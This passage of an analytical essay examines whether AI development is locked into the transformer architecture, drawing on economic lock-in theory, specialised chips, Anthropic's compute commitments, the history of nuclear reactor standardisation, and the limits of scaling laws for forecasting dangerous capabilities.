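Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The a and b terms are the starting payoffs, with a_R above b_R and b_S above a_S. The terms r and s show how much each earlier adoption adds. If they are positive, a type S adopter gives up B as soon as A's lead is big enough:

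n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose each adopter's favourite starts at 10, the other technology starts at 7, and every earlier adoption adds 2. One possible run goes like this:

| Adopter | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Total (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 7 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | S | 9 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 9 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 9 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 4–1 |

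The fifth adopter prefers B but chooses A, and everyone afterwards also chooses A. If the third and fourth adopters had been type S, B would have led 3–1 and won the whole market. With these numbers, whichever option first leads by two wins, and that takes only four adopters on average.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all adopters are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. Everyone chooses A. After 50 adoptions, A is worth 60 to the next adopter, and B would be worth 158 if it had as many users. But the first person to switch to B would get only 8, so a subsidy would have to exceed 52 to persuade them. Arthur concluded that small subsidies and taxes often can't undo lock-in.

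In Arthur's model, adopters can't wait or change their minds, and they don't think about what later adopters will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody has a reason to sell it at a loss until it catches on. AI companies are much more flexible. They release new models every few months, and a company like Google could afford to run a promising design at a loss for years. But Arthur also showed in his 1989 article that adopters who look ahead can make lock-in worse, since they avoid a technology that they expect others to avoid. Startups with unusual designs have the same problem with later investors.

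### When lock-in is a mistake

Economists disagree about how often this is harmful. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, point out that early choices affect later ones in any economy with durable goods, and that this is usually fine. They illustrate the exceptions with VHS and Beta, two competing video recorder formats. If the formats were equally good, it didn't matter that VHS won by chance. If Beta later turned out to be better and nobody could have known beforehand, buyers might regret choosing VHS, but they made no avoidable mistake. The market failed only if people could have known that Beta was better, had a practical way to adopt it, and ended up with VHS anyway.

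The cost of switching matters too. If a new architecture would save a lab $5 billion over its lifetime but cost $8 billion to adopt, the lab is right to keep the old one. Liebowitz and Margolis think markets rarely stay with an inferior technology when switching would be worth the cost, because anyone who can see a large gain has a reason to organise the switch. They also dispute the most famous example, the economist Paul David's claim that typists are stuck with the inferior QWERTY keyboard.

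By this standard, the transformer's dominance is a market failure only if somebody already knows of a better architecture and a feasible way to adopt it. Nobody has shown that at the scale of a frontier model. But what people know depends on which experiments they fund. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model by Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. A planner who cared about the long run would test the neglected option more than private adopters do, and Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this failure could in principle be fixed. In AI, the avoidable mistake would then be failing to test other architectures. The standard also includes benefits to society as a whole, so a lab could choose the most profitable design and still pass over one that was better overall.

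### The hardware lottery

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, sets out David's three conditions for lock-in: parts that must work together, costs that fall with scale, and investments that are hard to reverse. AI meets all three to some extent, and the first is clearest in chips and software.

In a 2020 essay that introduced the term "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic training methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a very large image network. A year later, a Stanford-led team trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips, developed mainly for video games.

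Graphics chips have since changed to suit neural networks. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers, but only about 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A transformer spends most of its computation on matrix multiplication. A design that can't express its main calculation as matrix multiplication could perform operations up to 15 times more slowly on the same chip.

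This happened to Mamba, the best-known state-space model. Albert Gu and Tri Dao released it in 2023 with a central step that couldn't use the chip's matrix circuits. In 2024 they restricted the mathematics of that step so that most of it became matrix multiplication, and the new layer ran two to eight times faster. The hardware influenced which kind of state-space model survived, though it didn't keep such models out.

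Software adds to the transformer's lead because a new type of layer starts without the years of improvements that attention has had. Dao also led the work on one of these improvements, FlashAttention, a 2022 program that computes attention in blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory. It gives the same results as standard attention but made training GPT-2 up to three times faster.

Staff expertise is a weaker barrier to switching architectures. An engineer who has scaled up several transformers knows which settings make training fail, and some of that knowledge would lose its value after a switch. But Dao helped make attention faster and helped invent a leading alternative to it, so the skills overlap.

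### Chips that only run transformers

Some companies have gone further and designed chips for one architecture. In 2024 Etched, a California startup, announced a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers. Removing the circuits that other models need leaves more room for matrix multiplication. Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips could replace 160 H100s, though no independent tests supported this at the time. Its chief executive accepted that the company would fail if transformers went out of use.

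Etched now has customers. Marlowe, founded in May 2026 to build data centres with chips from Nvidia's rivals, was due to open its first site in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Marlowe raises a $277M seed to run AI*). The site uses Etched chips and will mainly serve one large AI coding company.

Google is reportedly developing an even more specialised chip, "Frozen v2", with part of the Gemini model's architecture etched into the silicon (James, 2026, *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*). Google's engineers expect it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the company's latest general AI chips. An earlier version of the project would have fixed Gemini's weights as well, so each chip could have run only one model. Fixing only the architecture would let Google load new weights after each round of training, as long as the new model kept the same structure.

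Google hopes to deploy the chip by 2028, but as of July 2026 its engineers hadn't decided how much to hardwire, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google is Developing New Chip To Make Gemini More Efficient* (2026). The delay is a risk because Google would have to decide in 2026 or 2027 what Gemini will look like in 2028 and for several years afterwards. Once the chips were running, its researchers would have a strong reason not to change the hardwired part.

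### The Lisp machines

AI companies have built hardware for a single paradigm before. In the 1970s, most AI researchers in the United States wrote programs that manipulated symbols and rules, usually in a language called Lisp. Ordinary computers ran Lisp slowly because they often had to check whether a value was a number, a word or a list while the program was running, and had to keep clearing out memory that the program no longer needed.

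Engineers at MIT designed a computer that checked data types in hardware. It attached a small tag to every item in memory to show its type, so the processor could check the tag while doing the calculation. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., started selling such computers around 1980, and Xerox and Texas Instruments later sold their own. Many cost more than $50,000. They were excellent for AI programming, and companies bought them to build expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists.

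By the mid-1980s, Sun and other companies were selling cheaper workstations for general use. They sold far more machines than the Lisp machine makers, so they could spend more on each new generation of processor, and programmers wrote better Lisp compilers for the workstations. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year and Symbolics followed in 1993. Demand was also falling because many expert systems had turned out to be expensive to maintain.

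Lisp machines didn't keep AI researchers in the symbolic paradigm. Researchers lost some expensive computers, moved their Lisp programs to ordinary ones, and many eventually changed to other methods. This is mildly reassuring about transformer-only chips, but Lisp machines sold in the thousands and lost to general-purpose computers that sold in much larger numbers. Today's high-volume AI chips already suit transformers, so the economics that drove the Lisp machine maker Symbolics out of business now favour the dominant design.

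### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The best public evidence on computing contracts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of its stock-market listing. Anthropic left the total value of its commitments blank, so journalists and analysts added up the parts and got different totals.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion by adding up those to each partner, a week after writing about a $750 billion figure from a leaked draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also put the total at roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted only seven large contracts, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted two groups of deals with different starting dates. Anthropic then gave its own total in an amendment on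 November 2 (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), and a second amendment raised it slightly (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

| Total, $ billion | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 542–567 | Deals starting in 2026–27 and in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| 630 | Seven service contracts and equipment leases | Tully |
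| about 750 | Draft from the week before the filing | Parekh |
| about 800 | Sum by partner in the October filing | Parekh, Mowshowitz |
| 895.4 | Anthropic's total, including deals signed after September | Rijo |
| 900.9 | Anthropic's total on November 10 | EconoTimes |

The figures of 750 and 800 come from different versions of the document, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic's own higher total replaces both.

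Anthropic has years to pay most of this money. It has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. But the first year's bill is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts these long commitments with customers' freedom to leave at any time.

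About $213.8 billion, or 24%, of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments involves contracts that have exit rights or conditions still to be met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Other contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. The minimum payments to three cloud companies are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

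These terms can weaken the case for a more efficient architecture. Suppose a lab has to pay $70 billion for computing however much it uses, and a new design could serve the same customers with half the computing. The lab would still owe the full $70 billion, so it would gain only if it found a good use for the spare capacity. Anthropic could easily do so at the moment, since it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on extra computing at short notice, at prices well above those in its long contracts. If demand fell, a design that needed fewer chips would be worth much less to it.

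### The debt behind the chips

Other companies borrow to buy much of this equipment. In mid-2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a loan of about $36 billion for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would support their resale value for lenders who chose the safer portions of the debt. Those lenders would have some protection if the chips lost value faster than expected.

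The company that owns the chips now has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom therefore stands to lose a lot if AI developers stop wanting these chips. A new architecture could cause that, but faster chips from Nvidia or from Google itself are more likely to.

The longest contracts are for the least specialised things, such as data-centre buildings. Parekh puts the leases on Google's chips at five years, while the data-centre company TeraWulf has signed a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky. Over that time, Anthropic could replace the chips in a building several times and change its architecture each time.

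### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion of it immediately and the rest if Anthropic reached milestones. Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, using Amazon's Trainium chips, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Google and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power, buying its models and competing with it. In October 2025, AMD instead offered its own stock to a customer, OpenAI, which could receive up to 160 million shares in stages as it installed AMD's chips.

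A supplier can profit from an investment that an ordinary investor would refuse. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back, so its stake in the lab has cost it only what it spent making the chips. It profits if the stake is worth more than $3 billion, while a venture fund investing the same amount would need the stake to be worth more than $10 billion. The advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the chipmaker could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash.

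This kind of funding favours labs that use a lot of computing power, whatever their architecture. A startup whose design needed a tenth as many chips would be a much less attractive customer. Suppliers also have little reason to pay for research that would reduce demand for their products.

### What a new architecture would strand

Much of what AI companies have bought would keep its value if they replaced attention.

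| Asset | Use after a change of architecture |
|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power | Unchanged |
| General AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | Mostly unchanged if the new design relies on matrix multiplication |
| Low-level software | Engineers rewrite the parts that depend on attention |
| Staff | Most skills carry over |
| Transformer-only chips | Little or none for designs without attention |
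| Chips like Frozen v2 | Only for models that keep the fixed part |

Software could be a bigger obstacle to new architectures than it looks. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips (Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD), and the system that divides the work among them took years to build, according to Forlini. Having several suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them, but its engineers might have to write and test a new type of layer four times before they could use it on all four families.

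Transformer-only chips are still a small part of the market, so a new architecture would make little hardware obsolete today. That could change within a few years if Google's chip works as hoped and other labs copy the idea.

### Hybrid models already in use

If lock-in were already strong, companies wouldn't be selling models that replace most of their attention layers. Several are. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba in 2024, and NVIDIA, Alibaba and IBM followed with hybrids of their own in 2025. Cartesia, a voice AI company, sells speech models based on state-space layers. The developers of the four hybrids published these measurements:

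| Model | Design | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba | One attention layer in eight | 3 times the output per second of Mixtral, a transformer, on long texts |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba layers replace most attention | Up to 3 times faster than transformers of similar size |
| Qwen3-Next | One full attention layer in four | Over 10 times the output per second of Qwen3-32B beyond 32,000 tokens |
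| Granite 4.0 | One attention layer in ten | Over 70% less memory with long texts and many users |

Each developer chose its own comparison, and not all of the gains come from the architecture. Qwen3-Next, for example, would be much faster than the older model even with ordinary attention, because it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 32 billion. A threefold gain on long texts is a more reasonable estimate of what hybrid layers add. All four models run on standard Nvidia chips, so general AI hardware hasn't prevented companies from moving away from pure transformers.

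The Chinese developer MiniMax used a more efficient form of attention in most layers of its M1 model, then returned to full attention for M2 in late 2025. Its researchers said that their hybrid models had looked fine on standard tests but did worse at multi-step reasoning at larger sizes. They also said that the software for efficient attention was less mature, which cancelled out some of the savings. The weaker reasoning is a flaw in the design, but the immature software is lock-in of the kind Arthur described, since it would improve if more companies used it.

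Specialised chips could make that problem much worse. Even if a hybrid were three times as efficient as a transformer on general chips, a specialised chip that made the transformer six times as efficient would outweigh that advantage. Gemini's architecture is secret, however, so outsiders can't rule out that Google would be building a hybrid into the chip.

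## What nuclear power shows about standard designs and safety

The nuclear industry settled on one basic reactor design in the 1960s, before anyone knew which design was best. It has used that design for more than half a century, which gives researchers a long record of how the choice affected safety and cost that they don't have for any AI architecture.

A reactor splits uranium atoms, releasing heat and particles called neutrons, which split more atoms. In most designs, a material called a moderator slows the neutrons so that they split atoms more easily. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both jobs. Heavy-water reactors use water that contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Most gas-cooled reactors use graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant.

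### How light water became the standard

In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, as John Lindberg explains in *Nuclear Engineering International*. Operators could refuel gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors without shutting them down, which made these designs useful for producing weapons plutonium. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses Arthur's model of lock-in to argue that light-water reactors overtook them because the US Navy gave light water a head start, not because it was the best design for power stations.

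After the Second World War, the Navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water for weeks. A reactor could power one because, unlike a diesel engine, it doesn't need air. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's reactors, chose light water before finishing his studies of other designs. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled with liquid sodium in a submarine called Seawolf, but that reactor was less reliable. A submarine's reactor has to be small and dependable, but its power can be expensive, so Rickover's choice was little guide to what electricity companies should buy.

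Rickover's team then brought the Navy's design to civilian power. When the government shelved a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier, the team used the work for Shippingport, a power station that opened in Pennsylvania in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, had wanted to do more research first. By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and its main reactor suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

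Light water was a reasonable choice given the evidence at the time, but so were several other designs. Cowan cites a 1954 review of cost studies in which electricity cost an estimated 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from one type of light-water reactor, 0.65 cents from a fast breeder and 1.03 cents from a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The reviewer warned that even the difference between the cheapest and most expensive designs might be within the margin of error.

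Sales then grew much faster than operating experience. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant for a fixed price and cover any extra costs itself. It promised electricity for 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated a year earlier. US utilities ordered 13 nuclear power stations between 1962 and 1965. In 1968 the average reactor on order had a capacity of 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor that had operated for a full year had a capacity of only 200.

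Buyers in America and Europe also took confidence from each other. France had developed its own gas-cooled reactors and hoped its neighbours would adopt them, but US subsidies supported only types tested in the United States. According to Cowan, American orders persuaded Europeans that light-water reactors had made a breakthrough, and Europe's willingness to drop its own designs reassured American utilities. This is close to an information cascade, since neither group had much operating experience to judge by.

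France gave up gas-cooled reactors in 1969. Britain built them for longer but chose a light-water reactor for its last nuclear station of the twentieth century. In the United States, six utilities ordered large gas-cooled reactors in the early 1970s and then cancelled them. Three of the six were also planning light-water plants, and they kept all of those. Heavy-water reactors survived mainly in Canada and in countries that bought or copied Canadian reactors.

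### Were the rivals safer?

A light-water reactor has an important natural safeguard in that the chain reaction stops if the water, which serves as its moderator, boils away. But the fuel keeps producing heat as the fragments of split atoms decay. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 just after shutdown. The water is also under high pressure, so it flashes into steam if a pipe breaks, and operators need pumps and electricity to replace it. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011.

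Engineers call a reactor inherently safe if its physical properties prevent this without help from pumps or operators. Several alternatives to light-water reactors have some of these properties, but most have also had serious accidents.

| Type | Safety argument | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water | A tank of cool, low-pressure water around the fuel tubes can absorb heat | Fuel melted in a gas-cooled prototype at Lucens, Switzerland, in 1969 |
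| Gas-cooled | Gas can't boil, and a large mass of graphite heats up slowly | Fuel melted at Saint-Laurent, France, in 1969 and 1980 |
| Sodium-cooled | Sodium stays liquid at low pressure, far below its boiling point | Fuel melted at Fermi 1, near Detroit, in 1966 |
| Molten salt | The coolant needs no high pressure, and the fuel is already liquid | None at full scale, because nobody has run one at that size |

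Sodium also burns in air and reacts violently with water. Graphite can be dangerous when paired with the wrong coolant. The Chernobyl reactor had a graphite moderator and water coolant. When the water boiled, the graphite kept slowing neutrons while less water was left to absorb them, so the power rose instead of falling.

The boldest claim comes from *Technology lock-in accidents*, in which the philosopher Daniel Little writes that the molten-salt reactor carried a dramatically lower risk of meltdown and that lock-in to light water kept it from being adopted. The design would remove the danger of a steam explosion, which he considers the greatest danger. However, the cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima melted because of decay heat. A molten-salt reactor also has to remove decay heat, while containing a hot, corrosive and highly radioactive liquid. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran only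 a small test reactor, from 1965 to 1969. Molten salt may well be safer, but the design was never built at full size, so some of its faults may still be unknown.

Accident records can't settle the question for the other types either. If a rival design ran for 1,000 reactor-years without melting a core, its true rate of core melts could still be as high as one in about 330 reactor-years, at the usual 95% confidence level. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) gives the target for new American designs as less than one case of core damage in 100,000 reactor-years. Confirming that would take about 300,000 accident-free reactor-years, and all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000. Regulators have to rely on calculations instead, and *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) disputes that such calculations are credible for catastrophic accidents.

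Reliability is easier to compare. Cowan's figures, which run to 1987, show heavy-water reactors performing better than light-water ones, though the gap shrinks if each country is weighted equally. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had also performed very well since the mid-1980s. But light-water reactors kept improving. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that American reactors produced 48% of their maximum possible output in 1971 and averaged 90% in the decade to about 2011. Much of light water's early weakness therefore came from poor operation or inexperience, which the rival designs might also have overcome if as many of them had been built.

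Some light-water reactor designs also adopted their rivals' safety features. The National Research Council used information from manufacturers to compare ten proposed reactors. Two light-water designs of about 600 megawatts could remove decay heat passively, through gravity and natural circulation, as the helium-cooled and sodium-cooled designs could, but the three large light-water designs could not.

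Passive safety therefore depended partly on size, and smaller reactors cost more per megawatt. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) estimates that a 10% larger reactor costs about 5% less per megawatt. At that rate, a reactor half the size would cost about 44% more per megawatt. Utilities had a financial reason to prefer large reactors that relied on pumps, whatever the coolant.

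### The trade-off between standard and varied designs

Even if no rival design was clearly safer, the industry might have gained from keeping more than one design. In *Standardization, diversity and learning* (1996), Paul David, the economist who also made the QWERTY argument, and Geoffrey Rothwell weigh what engineers can learn from repeating one design against what they can learn from comparing several.

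The choice affects how many reactors a hidden fault can stop at once. Suppose a fleet has 50 reactors, each design has a 10% chance of a flaw that forces every reactor of that design to stop, and flaws in different designs are unrelated.

| | One design | Five designs, ten reactors each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reactors stopped | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that some reactors stop | 10% | 41% |
| Chance that at least half stop | 10% | 0.9% |
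| Reactors to learn from, per design | 50 | 10 |

Standardising doesn't change the average loss here, but it turns several small problems into one rare and very large one. That is worse if the grid can cope with losing 10 reactors but not 50. But engineers who study one design in 50 places should find more of its flaws before they cause trouble. If this halved the chance of a flaw to 5%, the standard fleet would lose only 2.5 reactors on average.

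A country can also use one approach after the other. In *Diversité, sélection et standardisation*, the economist Dominique Foray argues that the value of each changes as a technology matures. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied this idea to China, which was buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers, partly because of financing constraints. He said the variety could be a sensible experiment if China operated the different plants, learned from them and only then chose a standard.

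China later concentrated on two domestic reactor types, building about 30 of them after 2005, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). Construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable. Most of the fall came before the concentration, so it gives little support to Rothwell's sequence. Liu and colleagues mainly credit China's effort to make components at home.

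### What standard fleets gained

The best evidence for standardisation comes from construction costs. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared costs in France, where one state utility managed every project, with those in the United States, where many companies built many variants. The second reactor of a given model cost 12.4% less on average than the first if the same firm managed both projects. They found no significant saving when a different firm had built the first.

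They also studied construction times in six countries. In the table, concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for reactor models under construction, and a higher value means less variety.

| Country | Reactors | Concentration | Average years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 50 | 0.34 | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 23 | 0.67 | 4.9 |
| France | 58 | 0.47 | 6.5 |
| Canada | 22 | 0.36 | 7.1 |
| United Kingdom | 17 | 0.86 | 8.6 |
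| United States | 98 | 0.15 | 9.3 |

Britain had the least variety in reactor designs and still built slowly, so standardisation alone was not enough to make construction fast. But after adjusting for country, reactor size and other factors, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that less variety shortened construction. Their estimates imply that moving from the American level of variety to the French one would cut construction time by 9–14%. France built about 30% faster than the United States, so variety accounts for less than half of the difference.

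Standard designs did not stop costs from rising. French reactors went from about €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000, adjusted for inflation. American costs rose from €600 in 1972 to €8,500 for the most expensive plant in 1989. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the French increase to a move from the proven American design to larger, more complex national ones.

Standardisation also seems to have improved operation. Lester (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, found that American plants performed considerably worse because utilities had bought several types of light-water reactor and had few sites with more than one unit. Steady operation probably reflects better equipment and staff, but it is only indirect evidence of safety. Low costs are even weaker evidence. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that costs rose as a country accumulated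 nuclear patents, which they attribute to innovation mostly making reactors safer and more expensive.

### Cracks across the French fleet

France shows both sides of the trade-off most clearly. Starting in the early 1970s, it built 58 pressurised water reactors, a type of light-water reactor (Grubler, *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*). The reactors belong to a few closely related series, and the state-controlled utility EDF runs them all. EDF says in its *Universal Registration Document 2022* that its approach to safety draws on the cumulative experience of a standardised fleet.

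In 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection of the Civaux 1 reactor, EDF found defects near welds in the pipes of the safety injection system, which pumps water into the core in an emergency. EDF then checked the three other reactors in the same series, called N4, and soon found similar defects in two of them. According to EDF's *Update nuclear on May 18th 2022* (2022), laboratory tests later confirmed cracks at the third, Chooz 1, and at Penly 1, which belongs to another series.

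The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment. Engineers had considered the pipes' stainless steel resistant to it. ASN, the French nuclear regulator at the time, warned that the cracks weakened the pipes, which could rupture under major stress. Adding a spare pipe of the same shape and material would have given limited protection, because it could crack for the same reason.

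EDF stopped about fifteen reactors or kept them offline for longer, according to ASN. Investigators identified the layout of the pipes and the stresses from heat and movement as the main factors. The sixteen most sensitive reactors, four from the N4 series and twelve from the P'4 series, make up about 35% of the fleet's capacity.

EDF reported that its nuclear output fell 23% in 2022, down 81.7 terawatt-hours to 279. This was a 30-year low, and France had to rely on imports during a European energy crisis (Euronews, 2022). World Nuclear News' *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages* puts EDF's loss that year at a record €17.9 billion.

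Corrosion wasn't the only reason output fell from 2021. EDF had also planned a lot of maintenance, some of it delayed by the pandemic, and originally expected to produce 330–360 terawatt-hours. It produced 66 terawatt-hours less than the middle of that range, so most of the fall was unexpected. Corrosion and other unplanned outages both contributed to that shortfall.

EDF's response was also easier because the reactors were similar. Once it found cracks in one, it knew where to look in the others, and it could use a single new ultrasound method to measure how deep the cracks were. It then decided to replace the vulnerable pipes on all the P'4 reactors as one programme, which made the repairs easier to schedule. Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking* calls this the "mixed blessings" of building reactors in series.

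Some variety in France's fleet limited the damage. Its 32 older reactors of 900 megawatts are closer to the original American design and were less sensitive to stress corrosion. EDF found none in the safety injection pipes of one of them, Chinon B3. If all 56 reactors then in service had used the N4 pipe layout, EDF might have had to stop most of the fleet. ASN had said in 2013 that the electricity system needed spare capacity in case several reactors developed the same fault. A country can therefore protect itself while keeping a standard fleet, but it has to pay for spare capacity that is idle most of the time.

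### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Investors had much less influence over reactors than they have over AI models. A navy chose light-water reactors, and government subsidies spread them. In France, state engineers held powerful positions in the ministries and nationalised industries, as Gabrielle Hecht describes in *Political Designs*. The nuclear case can show what happens after an industry settles on a design, but it is poor evidence that private investors would settle on the wrong one.

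AI companies also release new models every few months, while a reactor in a rich country took 7.4 years to build on average. An AI company could therefore abandon a flawed architecture much sooner than EDF could replace a reactor. But companies also get less operating experience with each model before releasing the next, and a new flaw can reach millions of users in a day.

Regulation can make a standard design both safer and harder to replace. Lindberg points out that nuclear rules developed alongside light-water reactors, which makes it harder to license any other design. Little reports that a molten-salt company in the United States expected to wait at least ten years for approval. AI companies can release a model with a new architecture much more easily, but they face no mandatory inspection comparable to the one that led EDF to discover the cracks.

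EDF could act quickly because it owned every reactor and had a regulator checking its work. AI companies that use transformers compete with each other and keep much of what they know about their models secret. In that respect they look more like the American reactor builders, whose experience with a design did little to help other firms that built the same one.

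## What a common architecture gives safety work

A common AI architecture could help safety much as France's standard reactors helped EDF with repairs. It should make the next, larger model easier to predict and let researchers use the same safety tools at many companies. Both benefits are real, but they depend less on the transformer itself than one might expect.

### Predicting a model's error

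Developers can predict a new language model's loss, which is its average error on unseen text, quite accurately. To calculate the loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is 0.69, compared with 2.30 at a probability of 10%.

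A scaling law estimates this average before anyone trains the model. Researchers at DeepMind, led by Jordan Hoffmann, published a well-known version in 2022 after training more than 400 transformers:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the predicted error, N is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain even if the model and its training data were unlimited in size, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The DeepMind team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

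For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, would need about 100 times the computing power. Its predicted error is:

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

In terms of probability, the model's typical confidence in the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%.

Labs have used such formulas successfully. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted the model's final error on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions help a developer notice early if a training run is going wrong and give it some idea of the performance its money will buy.

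Other architectures also follow scaling laws. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan found that the error of older recurrent networks fell steadily with size too, although these networks made less use of long texts than transformers did. A lab that switched architectures would have to estimate new scaling-law constants, but it could do so with small models. The transformer's advantage is its track record, because developers have checked its scaling laws on models thousands of times larger than those used to derive them.

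The constants also change as training improves, even when the architecture doesn't. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, while better recipes, which included changes to the architecture and training settings, cut it 3.7-fold. The experiments were tiny by current standards. But better data should also help other architectures, so a lab that gave up the transformer would probably keep the gain from data, which was the larger of the two.

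### What the error leaves out

Safety researchers mostly want to know when a model will be able to do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. The average error is a poor guide to this because dangerous knowledge makes up very little of the text. If one token in a million concerned a certain weapon, and the model's error on those tokens fell from 3 to 1, that would lower its average error by only 0.000002.

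Many tasks also require a long series of steps to go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task without a mistake 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. Gradual improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability at the whole task.

Even if each ability appeared at a fixed level of error, someone would have to know that level in advance to predict the ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's error scale.

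The formula also covers only pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but says it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later training can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch finds that the best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

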